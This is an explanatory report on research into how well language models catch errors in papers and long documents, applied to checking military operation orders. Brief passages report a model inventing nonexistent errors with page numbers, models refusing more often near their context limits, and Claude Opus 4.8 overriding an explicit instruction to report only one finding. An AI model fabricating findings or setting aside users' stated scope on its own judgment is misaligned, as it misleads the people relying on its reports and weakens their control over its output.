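Numerical errors were among the easiest to find. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80% of them in both astrophysics and machine learning, but only 22% and 29% of the citation errors, respectively. A model can catch a wrong total using only the paper it is reading, but to catch a misreported finding, it has to know or look up what another paper contains.

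Detection generally rose with severity, and the best systems found more than half of even the subtle errors. General errors did not follow this pattern. The nine capable reviewers of the machine-learning papers found, on average, 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors were things like typos and repeated words. The clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results, and references to evidence missing from the paper.

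The models caught spelling mistakes more often than ordinary contradictions. An officer who sees that an assistant has corrected every typo in an order should not assume that it has also checked the routes against the bridge table. Some of the planted errors were references to missing evidence. In one example, an altered sentence justified a choice of equipment by citing preliminary checks that the paper did not report. This is fairly similar to an order that mentions a bridge "which carries 70 tonnes" when its annexes never give the bridge's strength.

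### Running code and opening the sources

Some errors are easier to find by calculating than by reading. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the full instructions found 91% of the numerical errors and 71% of the mathematical ones, while a single call to the same model with the same instructions found 79% and 55%. The tools made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, which contained less to calculate.

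During the astrophysics reviews, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts when given the full instructions. With the one-sentence prompt, it had the tools but wrote no such scripts, and it found fewer errors than the single call did. A staff that gives its assistant a programming tool should therefore tell it what to calculate. One obvious check is to compare each vehicle's weight with the rating of every bridge on its route, provided that the model can work out which bridge each document means.

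Skepthical, which has to download the cited papers and compare them with what the author wrote about them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers, but its logs show that it never did.

The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors and Claude Code found 60.0%, a difference that could be chance. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned much of the machine-learning literature. They classified 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning as ones a reader familiar with the field could spot without opening the source, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

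An operation order is closer to the unfamiliar field. No model learned in training what this morning's reconnaissance report contains, so a model has to open the report to check a sentence that relies on it. But Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics, mostly because its citation checker never selected the relevant claim. The checker picks at most ten important claims from a paper, then up to three more that look suspicious. Choosing the right thirteen statements from a division order would be much harder than from a paper.

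Skepthical's overall lead also shrinks when GPT-5.5 gets the short list of checks instead of the full instructions. Skepthical found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, while GPT-5.5 found 61.3% with the full instructions and 68.9% with the short list. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single call took a minute or two and cost about 50 cents. For a staff short of time, a good model with a short list of checks looks like the better place to start.

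### Errors that people really made

The errors a language model inserts may be easier or harder to find than those people make. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, avoided this problem by collecting real errors. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The papers average 18 images and about 13,000 tokens, which is close to the length of the 21-page Clean Sweep order.

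In May 2025 the best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and no other model found more than 6%. These models are now old, and some of the errors have no equivalent in an operational order. More than a quarter of all the errors were duplicated images, such as a photograph of cells that appears twice under different labels, and o3 found none of those. It did much better on faulty equations and proofs, finding 63% of them in at least one of four attempts.

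Precision, the share of a model's flags that match a known error, was only 6.1% for o3. Son and colleagues counted every other flag as false, which could understate precision, since a paper may contain unacknowledged errors. But experts who examined the flags on a few of the papers found only one genuine error missing from the list.

In one case, o3 wrongly flagged a contradiction in a chemistry paper that gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 M but used the acid at 0.2 M in its procedures. Both figures were right, because the first was for the final mixture and the second was for the acid before mixing. An assistant could make the same mistake with a bridge that has one rating for tracked vehicles and another for wheeled ones.

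Son and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the paper made errors harder to find. In 36 cases, they compared the models' results when given only the page with the error and when given the whole paper. With the single page, detection was 13.5 percentage points higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 points higher for o3. It was about 2 points higher for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which found almost nothing in either case.

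The better models seem to miss some errors because of the surrounding pages. But the comparison also gave the models a large hint, because whoever cut out the page already knew where the error was. Son and colleagues also left out errors that spanned several sections, along with all the equations and proofs. They would have left out the bridge problem, because no single page shows the conflict. The result is therefore a poor argument for feeding an order to a model one page at a time.

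In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested one reviewing system on both planted and real errors. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers on artificial intelligence, and their system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote four reviews of each altered paper. When a contradiction affected a main claim, at least one of the four reviews caught it more than 70% of the time. The system found 16% or 26% of the real errors in withdrawn papers, depending on how closely the review had to match the stated reason for withdrawal.

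Part of that gap has other causes. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, and some authors had explained their withdrawals only vaguely. Still, human raters who read 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A model may be able to spot the awkward fit without understanding the error. Anyone who plants errors in an order should therefore have a staff officer check that the altered passages read smoothly.

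Teo and colleagues also found that detection fell as the altered statement became less central to the paper. They measured centrality by mapping each paper's argument and counting the links between the altered statement and the nearest main claim. A bridge rating in an annex table would presumably be many links away from the commander's intent, even though the whole attack may depend on that rating. A model that ranks statements by their place in the argument could easily overlook it.

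### Errors chosen because they are hard to find

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 machine-learning papers, each altered to include one error, with easy errors filtered out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 identified the papers' main claims and rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. A fresh session of the same model screened out errors that looked too easy, then tried to find the remaining ones in the altered paper. Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. After both steps, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's remained.

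Five models then reviewed the papers, each listing up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT 5 included the error in its list 39.1% of the time, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 35.2%, Grok 4 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%. No model ranked the error first more than 9% of the time.

These rates are low by design, because the benchmark consists of errors that a strong model had already missed. They are weak evidence of how often a model would find a typical error, and comparing them with the higher figures from 2026 would not measure progress. The ranking is also uncertain, because GPT 5 and DeepSeek usually named nine passages while the other models named four or five, so their lead may partly reflect more guesses. Xi and colleagues did not run the models on clean copies of the papers, so we don't know how many passages the models would name in a sound paper.

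The benchmark is relevant to planning because the inserting model could hide an error by changing several passages so that they agreed with each other. Something similar happens when a staff copies an unconfirmed assumption from the warning order into the main order and three annexes, which then all agree.

### Missing text, second opinions and invented findings

A planner can also mislead a reader by leaving something out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made them subtler. In the final set, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 and the weakest system found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. One of these was the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

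An order whose Annex G has no entry for the Route Amber bridge presents the same difficulty. A model may do better if the instruction lists what each annex should contain, because it can then check for missing entries, but Litvak did not test this.

His results do support checking a document with more than one model. Pooling the general-purpose models' findings raised the total from 71 to 91. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found a similar effect on papers from eight fields. Their best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, while six models together found 83.3%. The best system used GPT-5.5 to read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. A single pass over the paper found 59.8%.

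It is less clear whether running the same model again helps. Litvak tried it three times and found no additional errors, while o3's detection rate on SPOT roughly doubled over four attempts. The models and the errors were so different that both results could be right.

Every additional reviewer also produces more to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers in catching those 71 errors, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct. Users of the system Nguyen and colleagues put online liked more comments than they disliked, but complained mostly about false positives and trivial objections. A staff with one hour to check an order cannot make much use of 51 comments unless the model lists the most dangerous errors first.

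Models sometimes report errors that do not exist. Parekh and colleagues planted three errors in each paper in a set, including absurd ones such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. When given eight papers at a time, the model found 4 of 144 errors and reported made-up ones, such as a "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers and explanations.

Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse under a larger workload, but the model had found 15 of 21 errors in one batch of seven papers, and one extra paper is unlikely to explain the difference. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address and, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge, may never have received most of them. An assistant that searches a headquarters' files could fail in the same way and still produce a normal-looking report. A simple precaution is to have the model quote each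 passage it objects to and to check that the exact text appears in the packet. A flag that fails this check can be ignored, but several failures suggest that the model did not read the document.

### What carries over to an operation order

The results for numerical errors probably carry over best. An order has many quantities that should agree, such as unit strengths, timings and fuel requirements, and a good model told to check them should find most of the discrepancies in a short order. The bridge conflict is somewhat harder than a typical numerical error in these tests because it involves comparing a load with a limit. Most of the test errors were two different values for the same quantity or a total that did not add up.

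A scientific paper also usually gives the data and reasoning behind its conclusions, so a false statement is likely to contradict several other passages. For example, the paper with 140 dwarf galaxies in its abstract still had a table with 14 rows. Orders mostly state claims without supporting them, and a single table row may be the only evidence against a false premise. Because orders contain fewer clues, detection rates for papers are not a reliable guide to detection rates for orders.

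The instructions differ even more. Every model in these tests was asked to review a document. Zubeldia's one-sentence prompt did not mention errors, but it asked for a referee report, and finding fault is a large part of a referee's job. The wording of a review request can also matter. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically for errors. An officer who requests a task list has asked for neither a review nor a search for errors, so the rates in this section are best treated as an upper limit on how often the same model would report errors in that list.

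Most of these papers were short by military standards. Zubeldia and colleagues limited their test to papers of up to 20 pages, the length of a small brigade order, and the longest paper in SPOT has about 46,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the length of a 300-page packet. Results may be worse on longer documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, scores on a combined measure of detection and precision fell from almost 60% for short research reports to under 10% for bond prospectuses, though those documents differ in much more than length.

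## Experiments on document length and the position of the error

A 300-page packet is more than ten times as long as most of the papers in the planted-error tests. Its length and the position of a false premise within it could both make the premise harder to detect. The best current models can retrieve a stated fact from almost anywhere in a text that long, even when it contains several similar passages. Noticing an error is a different task, and most of the evidence on it comes from older or smaller models, which missed more errors in longer documents and often, though not always, did worst on errors in the middle.

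### Needle tests and the middle of the text

In 2023 Greg Kamradt published a test that became known as "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. The tester then varies the needle's position and the length of the text to see where the model stops finding it.

In the same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, and found that the models used information in the middle of the stack less reliably than information at either end. Researchers now call this effect "lost in the middle". The effect depends partly on training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed one of Tencent's Hunyuan models as it received further training on long texts. At first, for inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model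 did worst when the needle was between 30% and 80% of the way through, but this weakness shrank as training continued.

Once models could find a single needle almost every time, testers made the task harder. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes one such test, MRCR v2. The model receives a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and it has to reproduce one particular reply. In the eight-needle version, it has to tell eight similar passages apart.

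Scores on the eight-needle version rose quickly in 2026. In March, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). A 300-page packet is about 200,000 tokens, which is shorter than either range, so its length should no longer much hinder one of the best models when an officer asks what load the Route Amber bridge carries.

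Models may still do worse on harder tasks when the relevant text is in the middle. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. They tested nine Chinese models on 50 problems in each condition. When the filler consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of the longest text and 8% of those in the middle. Three of the four newer models did about equally well in both positions, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro still scored 32 percentage points lower in the middle.

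When the filler consisted of problems without solutions, all four newer models did worse with the task in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the length. Zhang and colleagues had moved the task itself, not a fact needed for it, and a model surrounded by unanswered questions may answer the wrong one. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers with the task in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% with the task at the end. This confusion is less likely when an officer asks about a packet, because the request usually stands apart from it, although an order is itself full of instructions.

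Repeating the problem at the end of the text removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. At 8,000 tokens, it brought all nine models within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, it restored normal accuracy in two of the four older models that had lost accuracy, while the other two stayed 10 and 12 points short. Putting the request after the packet, or repeating it there, takes an officer no extra effort.

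### Does length do harm by itself?

A longer text usually also contains more material that a model could confuse with the passage it needs. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in performance comes from this material and how much from length itself.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that length harms performance even when a model can find everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues took short problems in arithmetic, mathematics, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

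The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler, which stops the model from using it but leaves the evidence just as far from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, lost at least 7.9 points on every task, and Llama lost 50 points on programming.

Larger models of the time did much better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The paper also reports a very large loss for Claude on general knowledge, but its Claude results for arithmetic and programming are identical in every column, so that part of the table may contain a copying error.

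A year later, Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about finding facts. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and, at the end, asked for the river's code. Liu surrounded that sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or more sentences of the same form about randomly chosen nouns. By chance, some of these gave the river a different code.

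Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time with neutral filler, even at 32,000 tokens, but only 11% to 21% of the time with competing sentences at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models also handled neutral filler well at up to 4,000 tokens. A fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% accuracy at about 2,000 tokens.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a competing code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right 97% to 100% of the time with no competing code and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one. Sentences about other nouns made very little difference.

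These numbers need careful interpretation because nothing in the text marks one code as the right one. If the text gives the river's code as 4821 in one place and 7750 in another, even a perfect reader can only guess. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 competing codes on average, so accuracy was very low partly because the question had no good answer. The best response would have been to report that the codes conflict, which is what a staff checking an order most needs to know, but the test gave no credit for it.

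Liu also repeated the masking experiment and found a similar loss of 11 to 18 points on general-knowledge questions at 30,000 tokens. But on the secret codes at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell 46 points when the filler was masked and did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Masking apparently lowers scores by creating gaps unlike anything a model is trained on.

This is a strong objection to masking as a measure of length when the task is to find a fact, but a weaker one when the task requires reasoning. Liu did not test visible neutral filler on the general-knowledge questions beyond about 4,000 tokens, and at that length, blank spaces alone cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%. A model has to do some reasoning to see that a 60-tonne tank should not use a bridge rated for 40 tonnes. So even if the model can still find both numbers, a staff cannot assume that length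 is harmless.

Du and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the problem and that copy. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about sets of documents. A staff could have a model list every crossing on the battalion's route with its rating and the weight of the heaviest vehicle, then check that list separately. However, somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and an officer who asks for bridge ratings already suspects that the bridges may be a problem.

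### How similar passages compete for attention

Liu explains the results by the way a language model weighs its input. To predict the next token, the model gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it is at that moment. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and draws on each token in proportion to its share. This is called attention, and a model does it many times in parallel. The share that goes to the evidence is:

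share = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here s₁ is the score of the evidence, s₂ to sₙ are the scores of everything else, and exp(s) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power s. The exponential makes high scores count far more than low ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence scores 10 and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens scores 0. The evidence then has a weight of about 22,000, against 1,000 for the other tokens combined, and gets 96% of the attention. One competing token that also scores 10 cuts that share to 49%, and four such tokens cut it to 20%.

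Length can matter in this formula too. With 30,000 irrelevant tokens and no rivals, the share would be 42%. The effect of length therefore depends on how low the model scores the irrelevant parts, and Liu's results suggest that these models score neutral filler very low.

Across 126,473 trials, the attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly a model did, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until the share fell to about 0.35, then declined steeply. Liu measured the share but did not change it directly, so this is a correlation, and a low share may not cause the failures.

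Nobody appears to have measured attention shares on an operation order, so applying this to one is inference. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) points out that the filler in the original needle tests was irrelevant text that a model could hardly confuse with the needle. An order contains much more text that is easy to confuse. Grid references are strings of digits, timings differ by a few minutes, and two battalions' names may differ by one number.

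A second value for the same bridge is likely to do more harm than entries for other bridges in the same format. The warning order might rate the bridge for 70 tonnes, a fragmentary order for 40 and an old slide for 55, and an engineer might give separate ratings for wheeled and tracked vehicles. Every amendment to an order can add another rival value. Liu cites earlier research in which models became steadily worse at recalling an item's latest value as updates accumulated. Similar format alone is probably not the main problem, because the other rows of the bridge table in Annex G resemble sentences about the secret codes of other nouns, which did little harm in Liu's shorter texts. All of Liu's longer texts contained rival codes, so they cannot show the effect of format alone.

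Removing superseded documents, or labeling them clearly, may therefore help more than cutting unrelated annexes. But two different ratings for one bridge may be the error the staff needs to find, and a clerk who removes one of them also removes the evidence.

None of the models in Liu's secret-code test had more than about 3 billion parameters, which is the strongest reason to doubt that competition matters this much. The eight-needle test also involves competition between similar passages, and GPT-6 Astra almost never confuses them. However, the test's instructions specify which passage to reproduce, whereas an officer asking for a task list does not say which of three bridge ratings is current.

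### Errors in the middle of a document

Needle tests measure whether a model can find something that is in the text, but a model checking a document has to notice that something is wrong, sometimes when no particular sentence contains the error. AbsenceBench, which Willison described in *AbsenceBench*, gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, then asks what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87 on poems but only 31 on proposed code changes, although models of its generation were already good at finding needles. Similarly, in Litvak's test on psychology papers, every error that all the models missed was a deletion.

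*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* divided its financial documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, and compared how well nine models detected the errors in each part. Six of the models did worst on errors in the middle. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 on errors at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end.

The weakness in the middle is not consistent across models. GPT-3.5 did best in the middle, Qwen3-14B without its reasoning step did worst at the beginning, and GPT-4o mini scored zero in both positions. Several other scores were close to zero, where a difference of a point or two means very little. The benchmark also does not make clear which measure these scores use. Seven of the nine models did best at the end, which is at least as clear a pattern as the weakness in the middle.

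Huang, He and colleagues (2026) controlled the position of the error more carefully in *Long-form RewardBench*. They tested reward models, which score other models' answers during training. They took answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each. They inserted a factual error or a harmful phrase into one copy, and a similar but acceptable passage at the same point in the other. They then checked whether the reward model preferred the acceptable copy.

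Huang and colleagues tested two models on 7,200 pairs. GPT-4o was less accurate when the error was in the middle of the answer, and its accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer. The other model, a small classifier that outputs a score instead of text, was most accurate when the error was near the end, and length hardly affected its accuracy. They suggest that this is because the pairs in its training data mostly differed towards the end.

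The effect depends on the type of model and its training, so it is hard to project onto the models of late 2026. The task was also easier in one respect than reviewing an order, because a model comparing two versions can look for where they differ. Even 8,000 tokens is little more than half the length of the 21-page Clean Sweep order.

Still, a model's weakness in the middle of a document matters for operation orders. The main paragraphs come first and the annexes follow in alphabetical order, so Annex G, the engineer annex that covers the bridges, will often be somewhere in the middle of the packet. Headquarters can easily test for this by moving Annex G to the end and running the same request again. If the model flags the bridge in only one of the two runs, position is affecting the result, although a few repeats are needed to rule out chance.

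### Errors in longer documents

Real documents of different lengths tend to differ in other ways, as they did in the financial benchmark. SPOT avoided this problem by comparing whole papers with single pages, but the single-page version revealed which page to read.

In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu (2025) used only Japanese software designs for a banking system, which are full of tables and cross-references. For each test, they took two related documents and planted two inconsistencies in the second, such as a process identifier changed from "execute" to "execution". They then asked a model to check that the documents agreed. They used five pairs at each length and ran each pair ten times.

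| Length in Japanese characters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| 500–1,500 | 82% | 93% | 92% |
| 1,500–2,500 | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 2,500–4,000 | 70% | 88% | 91% |
| 4,000–5,000 | 56% | 83% | 89% |
| 5,000–6,000 | 13% | 48% | 47% |
| 6,000–7,000 | 8% | 14% | 33% |

The figures are detection rates. Seven thousand Japanese characters are very roughly 3,000 English words, or six pages, so on its face the table suggests GPT-4o could not check even a short annex.

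At least part of the sudden drop above 5,000 characters came from a step before the check, in which the model had to rewrite the documents' tables in a clearer format. Fukuda and colleagues found that it sometimes lost information in doing so. These versions of the models could write only about 4,000 tokens in one response, and a document of more than 5,000 Japanese characters would probably exceed that. In other cases the rewritten text was complete and the model still missed the inconsistency. The paper does not give the share of each kind of failure.

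The gentler decline up to 5,000 characters is probably the better guide to the effect of length itself. GPT-4o lost 7 points over that range and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 31. Newer models can write far more at once, but nobody has published the same test on them.

In the shorter documents, the format of the tables made a larger difference than length did. GPT-4o found 53% of the inconsistencies in the shortest documents when it received the raw spreadsheet data, and 96% after it had rewritten the tables so that headings and values were easy to tell apart. Bridge ratings are usually in a table, so if a tool runs the columns together when it extracts Annex G, the model may be unable to tell which rating belongs to which bridge, however carefully the request is worded.

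### VeyraBench

The results so far suggest that long documents make errors harder to detect, but VeyraBench seems to show the opposite for false premises. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) built the benchmark from the Book of Veyra, an invented reference work on 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. No model could have learned its contents in training, so the answers had to come from the text.

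Eliav gave five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the book and asked them to state facts it contained, to state facts it did not contain, and to confirm false statements. Eliav ran Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at every length but stopped at 128,000 tokens for the other three, which could not accept the next length, 256,000. Eliav presented the same text in four formats: plain text, headings with bullet points, ordinary prose and tables.

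The models almost never accepted a false statement, doing so in 19 responses across the whole experiment. The highest rate for any combination of model, length and format was 8.3% (5 of 60 responses), for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters at 128,000 tokens. Most rates were 3% or lower.

The models did refuse to answer more often as the text approached the maximum length they could handle, for example by replying that they had insufficient information. The table shows how often they refused when Eliav presented a false statement.

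| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

A model can accept few false statements without correcting the others. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected at most about a fifth of the false statements. The models never stated a fact that the book did not contain in 5,760 attempts, but a model that refuses nearly everything would also get a perfect score on that test.

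The refusals are odd because the same models could still find most of the facts. Averaged over the four formats, Claude Sonnet 5 answered about 75% of the direct questions correctly at 512,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku answered about 73% correctly at 128,000. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of question were about different facts, but it suggests that near a model's limit, an officer may do better asking what load the bridge carries than asking whether 70 tonnes is right.

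The direct questions also help with the gap in Liu's experiment. Thousands of entries in the Book of Veyra have the same format, but each name is unique and has only one value for each attribute, so there are no conflicting values. All five models answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at up to 64,000 tokens. So similar format did little harm at lengths where Liu could not separate its effect from that of conflicting values, though these models were also much larger than Liu's.

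Format did affect accuracy at longer lengths, but not consistently. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of the direct questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other three formats. At 512,000 tokens, plain text was Claude Sonnet 5's best format. A headquarters that pastes orders in as plain text would have to test its own model to know whether the format lowers accuracy.

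### A premise in the question and a premise in the document

The wording of VeyraBench's false statements limits what they can show about orders. In one, the user tells the model that the star of the Flasb system is 500 thousand kilometres wide, when the book gives 412 thousand, and asks, "Is that right?" The equivalent for the brigade would be an officer who writes that the Route Amber bridge carries 70 tonnes, when Annex G gives 40, and asks whether this is correct.

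That question names the bridge, states the doubtful figure and asks for a check, so the model only has to look up one number and compare it. A request for a task list gives the model none of these hints.

The two cases also differ in where the error is. Everything in the Book of Veyra counts as true, and the only error is in the user's question, so a model that always favored the document over the user would get every one of these questions right. In an order, the error is in the document. The same habit would lead the model to accept the crossing in paragraph 3, and if it did check Annex G, it would find two conflicting passages from the same headquarters that are equally credible.

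VeyraBench is therefore good evidence that current models rarely agree with a user who misstates a long document, but it provides little evidence about how often they notice that the document itself is wrong. The most common failure on VeyraBench, answering that there is insufficient information, would also be fairly safe in a headquarters because the officer would know to open the annex. An officer who receives a neat task list that includes the crossing has no reason to check the annex.

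## What models report when nobody asks them to look for errors

Staff officers usually ask an assistant for a task list or a summary rather than a check of a particular figure, and they hope it will mention any serious errors. Tests on short texts suggest that it often won't. Some models almost always reported a danger when asked for everything important, but frequently left it out when asked about something else. One flagship model nearly always reported it even then.

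### Inattentional blindness in people

Psychologists call a similar failure in people inattentional blindness. Someone concentrating on a task fails to notice something unexpected in plain sight. In the best-known experiment, people counted how often players in white shirts passed a ball in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) recounts the experiment, which Daniel Simons, one of the review's co-authors, helped run.

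Experts can miss things in the same way. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists didn't see the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

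A gorilla in a lung has no medical meaning, so a radiologist might reasonably ignore it. Drew's team later asked 50 radiologists to check seven chest scans for lung cancer, and included two medically important abnormalities. Two-thirds of the radiologists missed a breast mass and one-third missed abnormal lymph nodes, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Missing more than the gorilla in the reading room*.

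Experience does not reliably keep people from missing unexpected things. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, probably because experts learn to filter out irrelevant details. But in a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Experience may help more when the unexpected thing matters to the job.

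The experiment closest to staff work is *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), which gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities in them. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. When it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% of the physicians marked it, but only 22% did when it was a normal eye examination in a passage about bones. Similarly, the nonsense in BullshitBench was probably easier to object to than an ordinary mistake would have been.

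Some of the physicians may have noticed the sentence and not bothered to write it down, so Hults and colleagues want researchers to ask people directly whether they saw the unexpected object. By that standard, much of the medical evidence does not clearly show inattentional blindness. The same uncertainty affects tests of language models.

### Shin's radiology texts

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow request makes language models omit dangers they would otherwise report. Shin made 64 short radiology texts by pairing each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air building up around it).

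Each model received every text under each of three instructions: an open instruction to report all clinically significant findings, a focused instruction to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and an exclusive instruction to report the nodule and nothing else. The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding.

| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
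| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin calls the difference the "inattentional gap" and calculates it for each text:

gap = R(open) − R(task)

R is 1 if the model reports the finding and 0 if it does not. Shin estimates the gap only from texts where R(open) is 1, so a finding that the model does not report even when asked for everything does not count as an omission caused by the task.

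The user would have found no warning in the requested part of the answer. When Shin reran the focused instruction, the models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases. In roughly 70% to 75% of the texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the work-up but did not mention the danger.

The effect was weaker in 36 texts about driving. When Shin asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead, the four models still reported a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, 58% to 97% of the time. Under the exclusive instruction, they reported it 8% to 33% of the time. Shin attributes this to the hazards being more striking. They were also more relevant to the request, since a driver who asks about the car ahead wants to avoid a collision.

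Shin also adapted the gorilla experiment by adding a star or a translucent disc to chest images. GPT-4o never reported the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but reported it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it 54% of the time when counting and 88% when describing.

### Flagship models and the scope of the answer

Shin then gave 24 of the radiology texts to three flagship models. All three always reported the danger under the open instruction. Under the two narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time, and GPT-5 never reported it in a valid response. Claude Opus 4.8 still reported it 83% to 96% of the time, in one case introducing it as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". Even when Shin told Opus that mentioning any other finding would count as a failure, it reported the danger in 96% of cases.

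The GPT-5 result under the focused instruction is based on only nine texts. In many other cases, the model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The nine are probably not a random sample, because they exclude the texts that GPT-5 reasoned about longest. There were 21 usable texts for the exclusive instruction.
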